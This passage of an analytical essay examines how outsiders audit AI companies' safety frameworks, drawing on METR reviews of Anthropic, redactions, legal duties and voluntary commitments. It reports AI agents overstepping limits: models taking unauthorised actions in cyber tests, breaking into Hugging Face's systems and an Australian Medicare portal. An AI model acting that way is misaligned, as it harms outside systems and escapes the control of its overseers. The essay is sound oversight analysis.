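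Some indicators in the index depend on a political position. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could think such a ban unwise and still test its models carefully. The institute also recognises that its standards suit some countries better than others. It gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation because Chinese companies may have less reason to publish voluntary promises when the government already sets detailed rules.

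Mistral, which came last, argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers who release their model weights, because their customers can adapt the models and add the controls they need. This objection is fair for some indicators. One assesses whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

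Mistral also called it a risk that a few companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but the institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms its index captures poorly. A discourse analyst who studies power would probably put it near the top of that list.

Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their views matter most for the existential safety grades, where no company scored above a D+, because those grades depend heavily on what a reviewer expects from future systems. Their views matter much less when the question is whether a company has published a framework, since anyone can check that.

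Discourse analysis can question all these categories because it doesn't require a fixed list. Like a checklist, though, it has no neutral starting point, as De and colleagues' broad definition of safety showed. An analyst who finds evasive wording at both OpenAI and Meta also has no agreed way to judge which company's policy is better overall.

The two approaches work better together. Researchers could read a few documents closely to find missing topics and ambiguous promises, turn their findings into criteria, and then score every company. SaferAI already does some of this. It lowered Google DeepMind's score for replacing the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", which a linguist would recognise as a loss of linguistic agents. In its summary of the company, SaferAI still praises it for those councils, apparently because nobody updated the entry, so someone has to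 read the whole document even when the rubric is detailed.

### Dependence on disclosure

Both rubrics and discourse analysis rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights because Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of protection. Those companies may still have protected their weights, and may have had good security reasons not to publish evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly.

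The choice of documents can change the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI explains that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. Neither ranking is wrong, but a headline calling one company safer would need to specify the evidence behind it.

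The Future of Life Institute goes furthest beyond companies' own publications. Its reviewers considered lawsuits, investigative journalism and independent tests of models, so reports that xAI's chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people could affect the company's grade. The institute also surveyed companies on topics including whistleblower protection, their internal use of new models, and outside evaluators' financial ties to them. The five companies that replied were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

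The survey fills some gaps, but the answers are still the companies' own statements. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company answered the survey. A company that didn't reply could therefore lose credit on that indicator and on any others where its answers might have supplied evidence.

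Companies can also write their frameworks to score well. SaferAI calculated that a company that matched the best competing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. SaferAI reasonably takes this as a sign that stronger frameworks are feasible, but it also means that a company at the median could triple its score by copying text, without hiring anyone or changing a model. A company that expected a discourse analysis could do something similar by replacing passive verbs with "we" and naming a committee.

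G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, is a milder example of the problem. It came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A company that takes advice on what a good framework contains should do well when its adviser scores it, so the result isn't evidence of favouritism. But the score partly measures how closely a company has followed SaferAI's idea of a good framework.

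Promises that companies write to get a good score can still be useful if someone enforces them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although SaferAI notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Without enforcement, a company can get credit for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card). SaferAI mentions this failure in its discussion of limitations, but it scores the framework as written.

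## What can published text not show about decisions inside a company?

Anyone could notice that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card because the release was public, but most of the decisions a safety framework covers happen in private. Outsiders don't see a company's staff arguing about a worrying test result or judging whether a safeguard is good enough, so they have to infer these things from what the company publishes. Even a close reading can support such inferences only to the extent that careful companies write differently from careless ones.

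### Strong promises and deleted promises

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 AI companies are keepers, which would hold back a dangerous model if their own policy required it. The other 100 are breakers, which would release it anyway. Before reading anything, an analyst should put the chance that a given company is a keeper at 50%.

Suppose 90% of keepers publish a strongly worded promise, and 80% of breakers do too, because such promises please customers and regulators and cost little to write. Strong wording then comes from 90 keepers and 80 breakers, so an analyst who finds it should raise the estimate only slightly:

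90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 53%

Now suppose that all 200 companies have made the promise, and that 10% of keepers and 40% of breakers later delete it. The chance that a company which deletes its promise is a keeper is:

10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

The ratio between the two rates determines how much the evidence changes the estimate. A ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged, and keepers use strong wording 1.125 times as often as breakers, so strong wording barely changes it. Deleting the promise changes the estimate much more, because keepers do it only a quarter as often as breakers. Leaving the promise alone is weaker evidence than deleting it, since 90 keepers and 60 breakers leave it alone, which makes 60% of that group keepers.

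There are reasons to expect something like this pattern in practice. Companies copy their tone from each other and from their lawyers, so tone varies less than conduct does. To delete a clause, somebody has to decide the company is better off without it. Comparing two versions of one company's policy also avoids most of the differences in house style that make it hard to compare two companies.

But the figure of 20% depends entirely on the rates, and other rates are easy to defend.

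| Keepers that delete | Breakers that delete | Chance that a company which deletes is a keeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% |

Companies that keep their promises might delete them fairly often because they take them seriously and don't want to be bound by a bad one, which is roughly Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic. Companies that break their promises might rarely delete them, since leaving a promise in the policy does them no harm until somebody tests it, while deleting it attracts criticism at once. If so, the bottom row could be the right one, and the deletion would be mildly reassuring.

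Nobody knows the real rates, because only twelve developers have published frameworks and few of their promises have been tested in a way outsiders could observe. The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. With the original rates, an analyst who was 80% confident in a company before the deletion would still be 50% confident afterwards.

An analyst who took Anthropic's deletion of its pause commitment to mean that the company would never pause training would have been wrong by September. Six months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. A pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident doesn't prove that Anthropic would have honoured the old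 commitment when it mattered most.

### Statements that cost something

A careless company can use strong adjectives as easily as a careful one. Readers learn more from a statement that a careless company would be reluctant to make. Economists call making such statements costly signalling.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. No reader of Anthropic's policy could have detected the gap, because the wording would have been the same whether the filters were on or off. An auditor should count the disclosure against Anthropic's controls and in favour of its candour, and record the two separately.

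When the law requires a company to disclose something, the disclosure is still evidence that the thing happened, but it is little evidence of whether the company is candid by choice. A statement that appears to harm a company's interests can also benefit it. A developer's warning that its models are extraordinarily powerful may frighten regulators but also attract investors.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

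METR has read nonpublic material about Anthropic several times. Its reviews allow a rare comparison between what a careful reader would have concluded from public material alone and what a better-informed reader concluded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It argued that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that they are probably not badly misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if they were. A reader who studied the modality could already have asked why Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four smaller claims that it is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This isn't necessarily a mistake, because several partial reassurances can add up to a strong one, but only if they are reasonably independent. One blind spot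 in Anthropic's tests could undermine more than one of them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the report to examine this part of the argument in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

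This difference in reasons matters for future models. If a model is safe because its makers trained it well, the next one may be safe too, but safety that depends on a model being unable to do serious harm won't last as models become more capable. Someone who compared only the two conclusions, both "low", would miss this difference.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A discourse analyst can list topics that a company leaves out, but cannot tell whether the missing examples would support or weaken the company's claims.

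The second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company wrote in its public report that the work had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and found in its November review that the public report had understated the acceleration.

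An analyst reading closely could have noticed that "not yet" suggests the company expects to reach the factor of two, and that the phrase gives an upper limit but no lower one, so it is as true of 1.2 as of 1.97. The analyst could then have asked Anthropic how far below two it was. But the answer was in the private version, along with the company's doubt about whether it was below two at all. The phrase is defensible because it matched Anthropic's best estimate at the time. Omitting the doubt is harder to defend, because Anthropic could have disclosed it in one more clause without giving competitors a number.

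Even with good access to a company, an outside assessor can remain uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed more than eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's main benchmark index was 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also wrote that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. So when published text leaves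 a question open, the company may not know the answer either.

### Who may redact, and who may review

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it would require outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with unredacted or only lightly redacted access. It has since changed the rules on redaction and review, and lists those changes near the start of its August report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR still conducted reviews, under terms that varied a good deal.

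Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed some minor wording and details but none of their conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may still write more gently from the start, and nobody could detect that from the published review. There is no particular reason to suspect it here, given how critical the review is.

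In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, but left METR free to publish its main conclusions. METR printed a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

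Anthropic explained that the confidential details it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because a company worried about the pace of AI progress has grounds not to publish ways to speed it up. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic alone decides how much to remove for this reason. Heavy redaction also isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. But that report dealt with whether AI agents might escape a company's control, a subject that reveals less about how to build a better model.

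Review can also improve the public text. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The February text relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic summarised but did not publish, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about staff use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these sources but does not assess whether Anthropic had good reason not to publish them. Often, nobody independent has examined whether a redaction was justified.

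### When did Anthropic know it had met its threshold?

In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As the policy allows, it relied on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A reader of public documents could have partly tracked how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In August, the company put the speed-up below two. About six weeks before the METR assessment, it estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR published its own estimate of about two on 5 November. Within days, and before the filing, METR's Ajeya Cotra compared that assessment with Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had already crossed the threshold. From August to early November, readers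 of the public record had reason to suspect this, and by 9 November they could reasonably infer it. A reader who looked only at released models would have had less evidence, because some of the evidence for acceleration came from models that Anthropic used internally.

The published text doesn't show when Anthropic began to *expect* the doubling. Anthropic can defend its timing as cautious, because it declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly shown the effect. A critic can point to the private August report, in which the company already found it plausible that it had passed a factor of two. Both positions are consistent with what was published, and dated internal forecasts would help to decide between them. METR did see forecasts for a future model, but the public can't use them to date the expectation.

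The filing's legal status doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic could face liability for misleading investors, so it had a reason to be accurate in the filing that it doesn't have in a blog post. But liability for leaving out a risk also encourages lawyers to mention risks early. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but a draft may have existed for weeks, so the order of publication isn't evidence that METR prompted it.

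### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

| What happened | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on contractors' chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026, in the risk report |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a test | January 2026 | By 9 September 2026, in an Anthropic research post |
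| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | September 2026, when the Australian government heard of it |
| OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | 7 August 2026 | The same day, in part, from Axios |

A gap in this table may mean that the company didn't know about an incident, not that it concealed one. Anthropic didn't know about the January incident in July, when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and announced three other incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records. Staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found the fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the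 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's statement in July was sincere but incomplete, and no analysis of its wording could have revealed the omission. The outside review helped before the reviewers had written anything, because preparing for it led Anthropic's staff to look in places they had overlooked.

Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the June breach until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An outsider can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI's staff discovered the breach in June and chose to stay silent until September, or discovered it late because monitoring failed and then reported it quickly.

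In its legal framework from May, a month before the breach, OpenAI promised to report safety incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. To check whether it kept that promise, an auditor would need to know which law applied in Australia and when OpenAI's duty to report began. When the duty began depends on the internal alert, the first message about it and who received it. Someone reading the framework in July could not have known that there was an incident to report.

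### A framework that probably changed a decision

Auditing the wording of frameworks has little point unless frameworks sometimes affect what companies do. The most promising evidence that they do comes from OpenAI. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing work on a new model and had voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI confirmed the main facts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

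OpenAI gives two main reasons for pausing training. One is preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The other is that, during an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in would have alarmed OpenAI's managers even if the company had never published a framework, so it is too simple to report that OpenAI paused training *under* its framework, although the framework was part of its stated explanation.

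A smaller decision in the same post is better evidence, because OpenAI links a specific change to a category in its framework. OpenAI had already required its new monitoring for training and testing with tools. Once it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, citing the possible critical rating. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

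It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, yet some Astra training continued in environments that met the new security rules. OpenAI wrote that the model "may" meet the threshold, and a company can reasonably respond to a possibility with less than a full halt. But "may" also leaves it unclear whether the duty to halt had begun. An auditor with the records of the meeting where staff settled on that word could tell whether they chose it because the tests were ambiguous or because a firmer word would have stopped the project.

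Anthropic attributed its summer pause to the incidents, and by then its policy no longer contained the old duty to stop, so the pause is not a second case of this kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". His complaint applies to both companies, because readers learned about the pauses from announcements and the companies set the length themselves.

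### Where the missing evidence is

No single source would fill all these gaps, and each has weaknesses of its own.

| What an auditor wants to know | Who or what could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone proposed stopping, and why others disagreed | Minutes, drafts and messages | People may keep the real argument out of writing |
| Whether a safeguard was running on a given day | Test and system logs | A search can miss the relevant records |
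| Why staff made a decision, and whether they felt free to object | Interviews | Memory, loyalty and fear of dismissal |
| Whether anyone consults the framework in ordinary work | Observation over weeks or months | People behave differently in front of an observer |
| Whether withheld evidence supports the public conclusion | Reviewers with access | The public has to trust the reviewers |

An auditor could have used logs to find the gap in Anthropic's filters within a day, but might never have found it through interviews if everyone believed the filters were on. For Anthropic's threshold, the useful records are forecasts and minutes. For the Medicare breach, an auditor would start with the alert logs and then interview the people who received the alerts. Motives are the hardest to establish, as the Baker panel found at BP even with internal documents and interviews.

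Observation is the least common of these. METR came closest to it in its work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that this work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work focused mainly on the pace of research. A study of how staff use the safety policy when they decide whether to release a model would need a similar commitment from both sides.

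*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside reviewers should not put most of their effort into verifying companies' claims yet, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and readers could judge how well the evaluators had done their job. METR's November assessment shows how difficult this is, since the public got the conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Cotra accepts that reviewers will have to leave some things out to protect companies' secrets.

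Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was part of the job.

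The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while talking to an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose messages it dislikes. An analyst could not learn which happened by comparing the verbs in the two statements. The useful evidence would be the text of the rule, the messages to METR, the investigators' findings and, above all, how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

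In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could be true even if OpenAI was entitled to make the dismissals. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whatever legal protection whistleblowers have. An evaluator who hears fewer complaints can't easily tell whether there are fewer problems.

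## Does exposing a company's framing change what the company does?

Critical discourse analysts usually hope their readings will help change something. Nobody seems to have measured whether a critical reading of an AI company's documents changed what the company did, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Researchers there have studied whether companies eventually act on their promises or use them to conceal inaction, and how companies respond to public criticism.

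### Two accounts of corporate promises

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend aspirational talk, in which a company announces ideals it doesn't yet live up to. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (CSR is corporate social responsibility), they argue that a gap between words and conduct can be useful, because a company that describes a better version of itself gives staff and critics a standard to hold it to. They accept that companies also talk to deceive, but they worry that if critics attack every gap, companies will promise only what they already do.

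For *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert interviewed people involved with the Equator Principles, voluntary environmental and social standards for financing large projects such as dams and pipelines. They found some evidence that banks that signed partly for appearances gradually became more committed. The interviews show how people came to talk about the standards, but not how many harmful projects the banks turned down.

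The opposing account starts from decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily practice that investigators found at BP. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further and described "organised hypocrisy", in which an organisation facing incompatible demands satisfies one group with talk and another with action. The talk then makes it easier to act the other way. In *Organized Hypocrisy, Organizational Façades, and Sustainability Reporting*, Cho, Laine and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to two American oil companies during the debate over drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. They argue that contradictory pressures practically require companies to be hypocritical, so sustainability reports are unlikely ever to become substantive. They offer the two companies as an illustration, so the study can't show how common the pattern is.

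A larger comparison also supports the sceptics' view. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Members that ignored the code faced no real penalty. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, and found that the members were improving their environmental performance more slowly.

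Anthropic's policy fits both accounts. Williams and Freund note that, by Karnofsky's account, a lot of effort went into the protections the old policy required against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept those protections in version 3.0, so the promise seems to have had some effect, even if the filters did not cover every conversation. But Anthropic turned a more demanding standard, protecting its models from theft by governments, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

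The policy also had an effect that nobody could have predicted from its wording in 2023. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which Williams and Freund observe became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the best evidence in AI that companies' voluntary statements can lead to binding duties. A sceptic could reply that lawmakers who start from companies' own policies will ask for less than they otherwise would.

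Both accounts predict a gap between words and conduct when a promise is new, so finding one doesn't favour either. They differ about what happens next. If the promise is working as an aspiration, budgets and staffing should shift towards it, employees should sometimes win arguments by citing it, and the company should keep it when it becomes expensive. A researcher would also need to follow similar companies that made no promise, because the whole industry may be improving for other reasons. The researcher also has to set a deadline in advance, because otherwise a defender of aspirational talk can always say the company needs more time.

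### How criticism reaches a company

Criticism often changes a company's words first. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that the targeted companies made significantly more claims about their good works afterwards, especially when the boycott got a lot of media attention. An analyst who measured success by the company's next report would have counted these boycotts as successful.

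Publicity can also change what companies do. The US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about companies whose fines were above a certain cut-off. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared penalties just above and just below that cut-off, and found that nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a release. One press release improved compliance as much as about 210 extra inspections would have. But these releases announced fines for violations that inspectors had found on site. A discourse analyst who calls a company's wording evasive has no inspection findings or fine to announce, so the effect would probably be much smaller.

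Two cases from AI show the same difference. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, researchers at rival companies criticised the omission, and xAI published a card in August 2025, about six weeks after the release. xAI may already have been planning to publish the card, and doing so didn't require it to change the model. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised, and within about a week told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. The exposure changed what OpenAI did, but Vox had revealed the contents of private contracts, which nobody could have found by reading OpenAI's public documents.

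Employees can press a company from inside, particularly one that recruits people who care about safety, but they don't always succeed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. A critical reading published in those months might have given the worried employees an argument, but managers might have ignored it too.

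Investors seem to pay less attention than critics hope. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes*, tracked 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Companies got better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets. When 88 of them missed their targets, the researchers found no significant reaction from the stock market, the media or the rating agencies. A company with those incentives can benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty for missing it, as sceptics would predict.

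### How criticism can backfire

In the same study, another 320 companies stopped reporting on their targets. This is good evidence that goals disappear quietly, but it doesn't show that critics caused the silence, since hardly anyone had been watching. Carlos and Lewis (2018) address that question more directly in *Strategic Silence*. They found that some companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of firms with good environmental and social records, didn't publicise their membership. They explain the silence as a way to avoid accusations of hypocrisy, so even a company with good news may keep quiet if it expects critics to contrast the news with its failings.

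Other evidence suggests that scrutiny makes companies more honest. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) compared 4,750 companies from 45 countries. Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose only flattering information, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny. Those countries also differ from the others in many other ways, so scrutiny may not be the whole cause.

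For AI companies, the risk that criticism leads to vaguer writing is probably greatest with precise commitments. Anthropic's old pause commitment was specific enough for critics to show exactly how it changed, but they have nothing to compare when a developer has no framework. If criticism falls mainly on the companies that write most clearly, their lawyers may advise them to be less specific. Critics can reduce this effect by giving credit for specific promises and naming the developers that publish none. They should also criticize a company less harshly for openly missing a dated goal than for deleting the goal before the deadline.

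### What changes when the law requires a framework

A company can revise a voluntary promise whenever it likes, and a critic who catches it breaking one can only complain. A legal duty limits the company's freedom to revise or break its commitments, and can also stop it from avoiding criticism by publishing nothing.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. *SB 53* requires large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to write, implement and publish a framework. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This should reduce unannounced changes like those Zhu counted, but a company can still weaken its framework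 if it explains why.

The law also covers what companies write and say elsewhere. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it forbids all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill added that exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

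New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duty for large developers, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is to implement, publish and follow a framework. New York used California's revenue threshold and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports, cut the penalties to a tenth of the original. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but leaves out earlier provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers. The duties could become more specific, because New York also created an office that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

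The EU's code of practice works differently, because companies choose whether to sign it. Signing is one way to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, and a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. A signatory must give regulators its whole framework but has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A discourse analyst in Europe could therefore be reading a different text from the one the regulator enforces.

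| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Follow it, send it to the AI Office and sometimes publish a summary |
| Misleading statements | Illegal unless reasonable and in good faith | The attorney general can sue over false statements | Fines for misleading the Commission when it asks for information |
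| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage serious safety risks | Nothing in the Act, though general state law applies | General EU whistleblower law |

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The more important change may be that the attorney general can investigate and demand internal records, which critics cannot do.

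California's whistleblower law protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to METR before taking it to the state might have no protection under this law, though other laws could apply.

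An early dispute over compliance with California law concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported a complaint from a watchdog group, The Midas Project, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group alleged that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

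A discourse analyst could help with the first half of this dispute by comparing every passage where the framework mentions these safeguards and checking how OpenAI explained them earlier. People who test models would have to determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for long periods. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The dispute also shows an awkward side effect of California's law: it penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company with a vague framework is less likely to be penalised. The legislature partly dealt with this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and when it uses outside evaluators, but a company can cover these subjects without promising much about them.

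### A "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding". The government announced no way to enforce it, and Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The companies had intended their 2023 commitments to last only until regulation on the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

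The document makes four promises, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, summarises as internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies already did some of this. The first promise is the most interesting to a close reader. As reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company will implement "robust" controls to "ensure" that none of its AI systems "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". "Ensure" sounds like a guarantee, but it describes the purpose of the controls. A company could install controls, suffer another break-in and argue that it had kept its word. (Duball's article prints "intended" instead of "unintended", which reverses the meaning, so an analyst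 should work from the signed document.)

In September the promises had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to hold" a board committee meeting.

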